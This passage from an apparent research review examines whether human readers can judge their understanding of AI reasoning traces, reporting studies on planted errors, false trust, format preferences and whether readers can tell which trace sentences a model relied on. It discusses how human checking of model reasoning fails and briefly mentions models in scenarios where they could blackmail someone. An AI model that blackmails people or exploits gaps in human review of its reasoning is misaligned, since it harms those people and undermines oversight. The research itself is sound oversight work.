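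Differences in average ratings can also fail to match differences in average comprehension scores. In *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* (2025), people either read health information or listened to it. With lay summaries from a medical journal, they rated the written version significantly easier (1.76, compared with 2.1 for audio, where lower is easier), but comprehension differed by only three percentage points, 72% to 69%. With material from the website WebMD, the difficulty ratings did not differ significantly, but readers got 75% of the questions right and listeners 55%, the largest difference in comprehension.

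### Program code

Code resembles a reasoning trace in that people often read it to find out what it does and whether it works. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) asked 38 bachelor's students, 9 master's students, 3 doctoral students and 13 professional developers to read Java methods, which are short named blocks of code. Each of the 63 participants read up to eight of 50 methods from ten real systems, and could look up unfamiliar terms online. They then clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Those who claimed to understand answered three questions without seeing the code, such as what a call to another method was for.

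Participants claimed to understand in about 69% of the 444 evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they made that claim but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so roughly three in ten claims of understanding failed the test. The true share may be slightly higher, because someone guessing among four options would get at least two of the three questions right about 16% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people understood a text but said they did not, because anyone who said so got a score of zero without seeing any questions.

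Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* and found such failed claims by bachelor's students in 19.3% of cases. They suggest overconfidence as one reason the students' results varied. But if the 19.3% is a share of the students' own evaluations, students were no more prone to the mistake than the participants as a whole.

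Scalabrino and colleagues also tested whether 121 measures could predict understanding. Most were calculated from the code itself, including the score from a program trained to predict which code people rate as readable. None had more than a weak correlation with claimed or tested understanding. The strongest correlation with test scores was −0.16, for how coherent a method's vocabulary was, and it was in the opposite direction from what they expected. The methods were all of similar length and each had only three questions, which would have made any real relationship harder to detect. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) did find a moderate correlation between code complexity and developers' ratings of understandability, but those ratings measure perceived rather than tested understanding.

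One of Scalabrino and colleagues' examples shows how readable code can be hard to understand. Four short lines, with plain names throughout, fetch a website's cookies and add them to a request. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell what happens if there are no cookies, or whether fetching them has side effects.

Interviews with five experienced developers revealed similar gaps between felt and tested understanding. Four failed to understand the method with the worst results in the main study, but one of those four still called it understandable. Three said they had understood another method, but when the interviewers asked what it did, one of the three realized he could not explain why it contained a loop.

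### What readers go by

Psychologists explain that such mistakes happen because people cannot directly observe how well they have understood something. They infer it from cues, some of which are unreliable.

Processing fluency, the felt ease of taking in a text, is one of these cues. It is informative, because a reader who keeps getting stuck may well be missing something. But students tend to think they have learned little when reading takes a lot of effort, even though effort is not a reliable sign of poor learning. In experiments where students drew what they had read about, those who reported more mental load rated their comprehension lower, but load hardly predicted their test results. The quality of their drawings predicted those results much better.

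In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they really can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

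A likely cause is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, found that people rated themselves more accurately when directed to the physical mechanism instead of the function.

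In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found across three studies that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. This casts doubt on the usual assumption that ratings fall because people discover gaps in the explanation they are writing. Some of the fall may be a general loss of confidence, so a lower rating after an explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

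Readers also judge their understanding by how familiar they are with the topic. Familiarity is a weak cue because readers have it before they open the text, so it can't reflect how well they followed the particular argument. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* (2023) found that people rely on it too much when they study material grouped by subject.

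The three explanations make different predictions about a text that reads smoothly but is wrong and one that is rough but complete. The trace about the 50-euro coat is an example of the first, since its plain sentences add 20% and 10% to get 30% off. A rough but complete version might read:

> 50, fifth off, 40. then 10%. of 50? no, of the 40, so 4. 36.

| What readers go by | Smooth but wrong | Rough but complete |
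|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | High rating, unless the mistake makes the reader stop | Low rating, even if the reader could reconstruct every step |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | High rating until the reader tries to explain why 30% off 50 would leave 36 | High rating if the purpose of the steps is clear, with a smaller fall after explaining |
| Familiarity with the topic | High from readers at ease with percentages, low from others | The same as for the smooth version |

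Of the three cues, only fluency predicts that readers in general will prefer the wrong trace. Readers who rely on the other two could still rate it highly, because neither cue depends on whether the argument is correct.

### Ways to improve self-judgment

Readers judge their own understanding more accurately if they first do something that reveals it. One effective method is to have them read all the texts, write a short summary or list a few keywords for each from memory, and then give their ratings. According to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*, adults' gamma rose from 0.27 to about 0.70 when they listed keywords after a delay, which means they ordered 85% of pairs of texts correctly instead of 64%. Sixth-graders, who often start near zero, reached about 0.40.

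The delay is essential because right after reading, people can still remember individual sentences, and they take this as a sign of understanding. Later they have forgotten the wording and have to rely on their grasp of the argument. Writing the summary immediately doesn't produce the same benefit, and neither does waiting without writing anything.

Average gains are smaller than the best results suggest. A meta-analysis of seven methods for helping readers judge their understanding, with 2,236 participants, found an average correlation between felt and tested understanding of 0.14 without help and 0.41 with it. This means that felt understanding put 57% of pairs of texts in the same order as test scores without help, and about 70% with it. Telling readers that the test would ask them to draw inferences and showing them sample questions had the largest effect, though the methods did not differ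 significantly overall. Rereading helped, as did writing summaries, listing keywords or completing diagrams after a delay. Drawing a concept map while reading probably helped too.

Self-explanation, in which readers explain the text to themselves as they read, had no reliable effect, but only two studies of it met the criteria for the meta-analysis. One found a clear gain and the other found none, perhaps because explaining took up the attention that readers needed to monitor their understanding.

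The methods mainly improved how accurately people judged their understanding (by an average of 0.46 standard deviations) and improved comprehension itself much less (by 0.13). People also don't test themselves without being told to. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that asking students to judge their understanding usually didn't help them learn, but they learned much more when told to recall the material first.

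Better relative accuracy doesn't remove overconfidence either. In *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, students explained what they had studied in writing, in a chat or aloud, or practiced recalling it. All four groups overestimated their understanding afterwards, by between 0.50 and 0.85 standard deviations. A researcher who asks for a delayed summary before each rating can therefore expect raters to rank traces more accurately by how well they understood them, but can't assume they understood the traces as well as they say.

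### How far the findings carry over

Most of the texts in this research are expository passages written to teach. Readers of such passages seldom have reason to suspect that a sentence is false, so these experiments provide little evidence about how well people judge their own ability to find errors in a reasoning trace.

Many of the tests also depended on memory. Participants in metacomprehension experiments usually answer questions after the text is gone, and the Java developers couldn't look back at the code. Some developers who said they understood the code but failed the test may have understood it when they clicked the button. A user can keep a trace on the screen and reread it, so the questions that Leroy and colleagues asked with the text in view are closer to how a user reads a trace.

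Metacomprehension researchers ask readers how well they understood a text or how well they will do on a test, whereas readability raters judge how easy the text was to follow. A reader could find a trace hard to follow and still understand it after enough work, so a low readability rating and a high test score could both be accurate.

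## Experiments that test readers' performance as well as their opinions

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have compared people's opinions of a model's reasoning with their ability to find an error in it, solve a problem with it, or tell whether the model's answer was right. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) argues that researchers need to evaluate readability, preference, correctness and calibrated trust separately. Trust is calibrated if people trust a model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

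### Planted errors and false alarms

To test error localization, researchers change one step of a correct trace and ask readers which step is wrong. In the museum trace, they might change the price for three children from 27 to 24 euros. Because the researchers know which step they changed, they can check whether readers found the error, regardless of how clear readers thought the trace was.

Researchers also need to include unaltered traces. A reader who objects to everything will catch every planted error but also raise a false alarm on every sound trace. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only one of the ten solutions each student saw was free of errors, which is too few to measure how often a student raises false alarms.

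Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, included more unaltered reasoning. They showed 800 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers one example each: a picture with a short social scenario, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either intact or had one planted flaw. The workers said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

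| Planted flaw | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About four in ten people reported an error when a step was missing, but 15.5% reported one when there was no error (first row), so removing a step raised the rate of reports by only 24 percentage points. Park and colleagues didn't ask where the error was, so some of those who answered yes may have been objecting to a step that was fine.

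Missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because they don't appear in the text. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. Either way, people often accept reasoning with missing steps, so a high clarity rating is weak evidence that every step is there.

### The same problem in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested localization and false alarms together with several kinds of opinion. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats:

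| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | A reply to the question, with no instruction to reason |
| Plain chain of thought | Steps in order, which the model wrote after the prompt "Let's think step by step" |
| Self-consistency | Steps from several attempts, with a score for how many reached the same answer |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller questions, each with its answer |
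| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template for the type of problem, then the template filled in |

For the museum problem, a Plan-and-Solve solution might start with a plan to work out what the adults pay and what the children pay, then add the two. A Least-to-Most solution might start with the question of what one child pays. Participants read solutions that GPT-5 had written for display, not its raw traces.

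Lim and colleagues started with 140 candidate problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. Nine were school arithmetic problems, nine were factual questions that required combining several passages, and nine were logic or symbolic puzzles. The solutions were short, averaging 3.8 steps.

The researchers recruited students in their own university courses, and 50 completed the study in time. Each student worked on three problems from one of the three groups and saw every problem in all six formats, in random order. Students picked out important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated the solutions to the third. At the end, they chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs.

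The students agreed little about which steps were important. Lim and colleagues asked them which step led most directly to the answer (the key step), which introduced an important fact, rule or check (the supporting step), and where the reasoning changed approach.

| Format | Alpha for the key step | Alpha for the supporting step | Named a change of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.37 | 0.19 | 45% |
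| Direct answer | 0.34 | 0.48 | 48% |
| Plain chain of thought | 0.30 | 0.07 | 58% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 0.26 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Least-to-Most | 0.19 | 0.05 | 56% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 0.11 | 0.09 | 64% |

These alphas are low for texts of about four steps. The highest, 0.48 for direct answers, may reflect agreement on "None" or "Not sure" rather than on a particular step, because Lim and colleagues counted both as answers. The last column counts anyone who named a step, whether or not the approach changed there, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The explicit templates of Buffer of Thoughts led the most students to see a change of approach, but those students agreed least on the key step.

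For the error test, Lim and colleagues planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Each student saw some formats with an error and others without. The table gives the results next to the students' opinions. Ease is the average answer, on a scale of 1 to 5, to "How easy was it to understand this reasoning explanation?"

| Format | Chose it as most helpful | Ease | Picked the wrong step correctly | False alarms |
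|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 3.66 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain chain of thought | 11 of 50 | 4.12 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Self-consistency | 0 of 50 | 3.61 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 of 50 | 3.62 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Least-to-Most | 11 of 50 | 3.28 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 of 50 | 3.08 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

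The remaining five students saw no difference in helpfulness. Lim and colleagues conclude that students preferred formats built on plans and smaller questions, but that the plain chain of thought helped them more when they checked the reasoning.

### What the counts can support

Most of these percentages are based on only 21 to 26 responses. The plain chain of thought produced two false alarms and Plan-and-Solve produced five. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.42, so the study provides little evidence that the two formats differ in false alarms. There is much stronger evidence of a difference in localization, which was correct in 21 of 22 responses for the plain chain and 12 of 21 for Plan-and-Solve (p = 0.004).

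The localization figures leave out students who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". If those students count as failures, the figure for the plain chain falls from 95.5% to 87.5% (21 of 24) and the figure for Least-to-Most falls from 90.5% to 73.1% (19 of 26). The order of the six formats stays the same.

The share of students who objected to a flawed solution varied little by format, from 92% (22 of 24) for the plain chain to 96%. That share includes students who answered "I cannot determine", so some of them may not have found anything wrong.

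Students who located an error often couldn't classify it. With the plain chain, 10 of the 21 who picked the right step also chose the right type of error. With Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 did.

Each student saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a correct version could find the error by comparing the two. This probably made the test easier than checking a single trace would be. The random order spread this advantage across formats but didn't remove it.

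The mix of problems also differed between formats. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors only in the Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts solutions, so the unaltered solutions in the other four formats include more of those questions. If readers raised fewer false alarms on the factual questions, that alone could make the plain chain look better than Least-to-Most. The comparison between the plain chain and Plan-and-Solve largely avoids this problem.

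### Preference and rated ease

Plan-and-Solve led the plain chain in overall preference by only two votes, 13 to 11, which is too small a margin to establish that students preferred it. A clearer sign of a mismatch between preference and performance is that Plan-and-Solve got about a quarter of the votes although students often picked the wrong step in it.

Rated ease followed performance more closely. The plain chain had the highest score for ease, the best localization and the fewest false alarms. The rank correlations across the six formats, calculated from the table above, show the difference between the two opinions:

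| Opinion | Correlation with better localization | Correlation with fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rated ease | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Overall preference | 0.06 | −0.44 |

With only six formats, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so none of these figures is conclusive. Least-to-Most is the main exception to the pattern for ease. Students rated it second hardest, yet they located errors in it almost as well as in the plain chain. The format divides a problem into small questions, which may make it tiresome to read but easy to check.

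The wording of the question seems to matter more than whether people give a score or make a choice. When Lim and colleagues asked students which format helped them understand most clearly how the problem was solved, 21 chose the plain chain and 11 chose Plan-and-Solve. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose Plan-and-Solve and 4 chose the plain chain. A developer who asks people which format they like best could be measuring clarity, confidence or both.

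Lim and colleagues point out that students chose Least-to-Most as the best format for finding where reasoning went wrong, although it had the highest false-alarm rate. The choice was still reasonable, because Least-to-Most had the second-best localization and the question was about finding errors, not avoiding false alarms.

The reliance ratings are less informative because students rated only correct solutions. They said they would rely most on the plain chain (4.04 out of 5), followed by Plan-and-Solve (3.88), but the study would have needed ratings of flawed solutions too to show that their trust was calibrated. The ease ratings also covered only correct solutions, and they came from a different problem than the error test. The results can therefore show that easy formats tended to be good for finding errors, but not that a student who found a particular solution easy was more likely to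 find the error in it.

### Solving problems with a trace in view

People also use a model's reasoning to work out their own answers. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, one saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and one saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer.

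Fernandes and colleagues chose ten problems on which the models often failed. The models answered five correctly, so a participant who copied every answer would score five. Afterwards, participants estimated their own scores and rated the experience.

| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
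| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Appeal, such as interest and novelty (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Practical quality, such as clarity and ease of use (−3 to 3) | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Summaries significantly raised trust and appeal but didn't help people solve more problems. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.4 to +0.2 problems, so any benefit was small. This is the study's best-controlled comparison because both groups used the same model.

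People with full traces solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. But they trusted the system more than people who saw only answers did, and rated its appeal and practical quality higher. Practical quality is the closest rating in the study to readability, and this group's was the highest of the three. However, participants rated the whole chat system, and nobody rated how easy the traces were to follow.

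The lower scores may have had causes other than the trace. GPT-5 supplies only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used another model, GPT-OSS-20B, for the full traces. They matched the two models' accuracy on the ten problems, but the models may still have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The full-trace group also had to click a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have helped by giving people time to think for themselves, but anyone who didn't click had to infer the model's answer from the trace. A stricter test would compare one model's full traces with summaries of those traces, and give both groups the same button.

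All three groups overestimated their scores. The answer-only group overestimated by 1.74 problems, the summary group by 1.96 and the full-trace group by 2.44. The full-trace group's error was larger because it scored lower than the answer-only group but gave almost the same average estimate. Within each group, estimates were only weakly correlated with scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10.

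Confidence in individual answers was slightly more informative. In each group, people were on average 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, on a 100-point scale. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. So asking people how carefully they read a trace can't replace testing them.

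Fernandes and colleagues suggest that participants took a pleasant exchange as a sign that they had performed well, which would fit the research on processing fluency. People who found the system more appealing did overestimate their performance more, but both measures came after the task, so the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

Participants' comments suggest a more practical explanation for the full-trace group's low scores. About 35% of that group relied mainly on the model for answers, while 21% worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. One in ten described the traces as a burden, and one of them called the responses "so incredibly long". In the summary group, 28% relied mainly on the model and 29% compared its reasoning with their own.

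### Accepting right and wrong answers

Many users only want to know whether to believe the model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people can judge this, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who would know the basic concepts but could rarely solve the problems. Each person judged eight of the model's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a $3 payment.

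Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, DeepSeek-R1's raw trace, a summary of it, an argument written afterwards for the answer, and arguments both for and against the answer. "False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The raw trace group accepted 129 answers, of which 54 were wrong, so its false trust was 41.9%.

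| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, false trust was highest in the answer-only group, and people with raw traces accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate as people without them. These figures don't support their claim that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with seeing no explanation. People with traces mainly differed in accepting more right answers, which is what a useful explanation should lead to. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the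 answer-only group to its limited knowledge, but they recruited all five groups in the same way and assigned people at random.

The differences may also be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for false trust overlap, at 38% to 57% for the answer-only group and 34% to 51% for the trace group. The evidence for two-sided arguments is mixed. In one analysis, readers made significantly more correct judgments with them than with answers alone (p = 0.032), but the confidence interval for the simple difference, from −2.6 to 17.0 percentage points, includes zero.

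Whether a trace helps people may depend on what they already know. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, 58.9% of judgments were correct with a trace and 46.7% without one. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, 63.6% of judgments were correct with a trace and 80.0% without one. Few people in this study were so sure of an answer, so this reversal could easily be due to chance.

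After each judgment, people who had seen some form of reasoning said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw traces. R1's raw traces also came last in Bhambri and colleagues' ratings, but here their readers made as many correct judgments as any other group. The one-sided arguments, which people most often found helpful, also led people to accept the most wrong answers.

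The relationship within the trace group is more striking. The reported percentages imply these counts:

| Judgments with a raw trace | "It helped me understand" | "It didn't help" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 55 of 62 | 20 of 38 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 43 of 51 | 11 of 49 |
| Judged correctly overall | 63 of 113 (55.8%) | 58 of 87 (66.7%) |

People accepted 84% of the wrong answers when they said the trace had helped, and 22% when they said it hadn't. They found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, so their opinion of it was only weakly related to whether the model was right.

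This doesn't prove that clear traces misled people. People were asked about helpfulness after judging each answer, so those who had decided an answer was wrong may have been reluctant to say the reasoning had helped. The 11-point difference in accuracy between the two columns is also not statistically significant. The difference was reversed with two-sided arguments, where people judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they didn't.

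In the study by Park and colleagues, trust likewise depended on what readers noticed. Those who noticed a planted flaw rated their trust at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for flawless reasoning. Readers sensibly trusted the reasoning less after noticing an error, which explains why average trust fell when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invented detail. But trust ratings can't be used to detect errors that readers miss.

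Park and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning from hedged (with words such as "might") to confident ("definitely"). With the hedged wording, 50.4% of readers reported an error, compared with 40.5% with the confident wording, while trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include readers of flawless reasoning, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

### Which opinions went with performance

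Ratings of ease and clarity have matched readers' performance best, though few studies have tested this. The plain chain in Lim and colleagues' study is one example. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the graph format was rated clearest, and students found the most errors with it. In *ReTrace*, readers rated the diagrams easier than raw text and summarized the model's strategy better with them, but they were no better at judging the answer. The practical-quality ratings in Fernandes and colleagues' study are the main evidence that ratings and performance can differ.

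Zhou and colleagues report that students preferred the graph overall, and that they also performed best with it, but Lim and colleagues found little relation between overall preference and performance. The two preferences are not fully comparable, because Lim and colleagues' students chose among six formats they had all seen, while each of Zhou and colleagues' students worked with only one.

Readers' ratings of trust, appeal and helpfulness, and their estimates of their own scores, were poor guides to how well they performed. One likely reason is that these opinions depend partly on whether people believe the model's answer. People can rate how easy a trace is to follow without deciding whether the model is right, but it is hard for them to rate their trust in it without deciding that.

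Almost all of this evidence compares one format with another. If people rate format A as easier to read and also catch more of the errors in its traces, that supports choosing format A. It doesn't show that when two traces share a format, people better understand the one they rate higher. A developer who scores a model's traces one by one needs evidence that compares traces within the same format.

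*ReTrace* came closest to testing whether readers can tell which of several traces they understood best, as metacomprehension experiments do with ordinary texts. Its participants rated the ease of a task and answered questions about the same raw trace. But each of the 18 participants saw only one raw trace, so the study couldn't compare a reader's ratings and answers across traces.

These experiments also did not test whether ratings of long raw traces predict success in finding errors. The solutions in Lim and colleagues' experiment averaged under four steps, and those in Zhou and colleagues' had at most seven. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues had people look for errors in a real DeepSeek-R1 trace, in a session of about 50 minutes that covered two problems. But all the participants used the *ReasonDiag* display, and none rated how readable the raw trace was.

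## Tests of whether readers know which steps the model used

A reader may understand a trace well enough to find the wrong step and still not know how the model used the text. Each sentence about the 50-euro coat is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from the line about 30% off how the model got to 36 euros.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a whiteboard. Someone has to solve a problem on it, but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. They may do sums without writing them down, or use private abbreviations, so an onlooker could misread the board. A language model works under similar limits, because it produces one token at a time and only the text carries over from one token to the next.

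Their other example is a program that computes a sequence of numbers, writing down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it reaches 42. It needs all five numbers, but readers can't tell from them what formula it uses. A different program could write every number ten too high and correct only the last one, so anyone who took the written numbers literally would be wrong. These examples show that a model could use its text differently from how people read it, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models do.

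### Deleting one sentence

Three of the four researchers had already run such an experiment. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a trace a later one depends on. To get a right answer for each question, they used deletion:

1. They split a trace into sentences and chose one as the target.
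2. They deleted one earlier sentence and kept everything else before the target.
3. The model wrote the next sentence again, always taking the most probable token so that random variation couldn't affect the result.
4. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was to the original target, on a scale up to 10. A score of 2 or less counted as a dependency, and 8 or more as no dependency.

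They couldn't test the sentence just before the target, because the model would simply have written the deleted sentence again.

Each question showed the problem, the trace up to the target sentence, and four earlier sentences as options. Only one of the four changed the target sentence when deleted. Participants also saw the beginning of the model's replacement sentence as a hint.

In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the problem asks how far he runs in total. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Six sentences come before it:

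| Sentence | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An opening remark that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | The numbers from the problem, including the 60 meters | B |
| 3 | The aim of finding the weekly total | – |
| 4 | A remark about breaking the problem down step by step | C |
| 5 | A remark about understanding the components first | D |
| 6 | The number of sprints per session and sessions per week | – |

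The correct answer is C, although B looks like the source of the 60 meters. Without the remark in C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B or D had no such effect. B probably made no difference because the problem itself still gave the length of each sprint. D is much like C, and a reader can't tell from the wording why only C mattered.

### Eighty readers, fifty questions

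The 80 participants all spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree. They answered 50 questions about 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school arithmetic problems. Those who scored in the top half earned a bonus.

Participants answered 29.0% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific or technical background, a master's degree, and frequent use of AI each made no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on a question, but taking longer didn't help. How well they expected to do had almost no relation to their scores (a rank correlation of −0.09).

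Participants were not just guessing. Their scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, while random guessing would have produced about 6. They also answered 37.8% of questions correctly on R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's. A group that guesses should not score that far below the 25% expected by chance over about 2,000 answers, so the Qwen3 questions probably drew readers toward particular wrong options.

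These averages are less certain than 4,000 answers would normally make them, because the answers cover only a small number of questions. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg don't report how much accuracy varied between questions. If the standard deviation between questions was 25 points, the overall average would have a margin of error of about 7 points, wide enough to include chance accuracy. The 16.9-point difference between the two models would still exceed its margin of error, about 14 points.

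### Agreement on wrong answers

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option. That is far more agreement than guessing would produce, but the most common choice was right on only 10 of those 25 questions (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which is not possible with 25 questions. The most common choice was also right on 40% of all 50 questions, so it was no more likely to be right when at least half of the participants agreed on it.

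Three of the questions with high agreement show what readers were going by:

| Problem | Target sentence | Most common choice | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of a dance class | "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." | "Let me calculate 25% of 16." | The same |
| Sheep in three cities | "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." | "And Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." | "Seattle has 20 sheep." |
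| Price of 16 glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | The calculation of the discounted price | "Okay, let's see." |

In all three problems, most readers chose a sentence obviously related to the target's content. That choice was correct in the dance class problem. In the sheep problem, the trace repeats the fact they chose just before the target, so deleting the earlier mention changed little. In the glasses problem, readers would have had to guess that deleting the opening "Okay, let's see." would make the model state the total instead of questioning its work.

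These readers agreed because they shared a habit that often led them to choose the wrong sentence. Raters who agree that a trace shows how a model reached its answer may likewise share a mistaken view of how it did so.

The agreement was still modest by the usual measures. If half of the readers chose one option on every question and the others split evenly, two readers would agree 33% of the time. Chance agreement is 25%, so the corrected coefficient would be only 0.11. The study is good evidence that a shared reading can be wrong, but with agreement this low, it doesn't show how often raters with an alpha of 0.8 would be wrong.

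### What the deletion test can miss

If a model has two sources for the same fact and either is enough, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the test counts both as unused. A participant who chose B in the sprint question gave the wrong answer to the question asked, but the model may well have used both B and the problem statement.

Other deletion experiments suggest that such redundancy is common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps and checked whether the final answer changed. At most 8.9% of steps were critical for any combination of model and benchmark. None were critical for R1 on GSM8K, the source of the arithmetic problems in the human study. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models could recover the right answer from other steps after losing an important one. *Measuring and curing reasoning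 rigidity* (2026) points out that a model could use several lines of reasoning, each enough to reach the answer, and still seem not to need its trace.

The test can also exaggerate a sentence's influence. Suppose a model gives one next sentence a probability of 41% and another 40%. Deleting an unimportant remark could reverse their order, and a model that always takes the most probable option would then write something different. In the sprint question, the model might also have mentioned the 60 meters one sentence later, but the test covered only the next sentence.

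In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to establish what caused what. They had models continue from the same point many times and compared the outcomes. Models often bring back an idea after it is removed, so the researchers also counted how many times they had to remove it before it stopped reappearing. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, statements of a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. A test that deletes only one sentence could miss such effects.

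Researchers could make the human test more convincing by using only dependencies that several methods confirm. One method in *Thought Anchors* (2025) blocks the model's attention to one sentence without changing the text, then measures the effect on later sentences.

Readers might do better on a hard proof, in which each result depends on the last, than on the easy arithmetic that Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg used. They chose easy problems so that participants could concentrate on the traces, but a model may hardly need its trace to solve such problems, and both models solved every one. All the targets also came from the first 20 sentences of a trace, where much of the text restates the problem or announces a plan. The researchers nevertheless expect readers to have the same difficulty in other subjects.

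### What this means for readability ratings

The study didn't ask participants how easy the traces were to read, so the low scores don't show that people misjudge legibility. Participants may have rightly found "Each sprint is 60 meters" perfectly clear. But the scores do limit what a high legibility rating can mean, because someone can follow every sentence without knowing which ones influenced the model.

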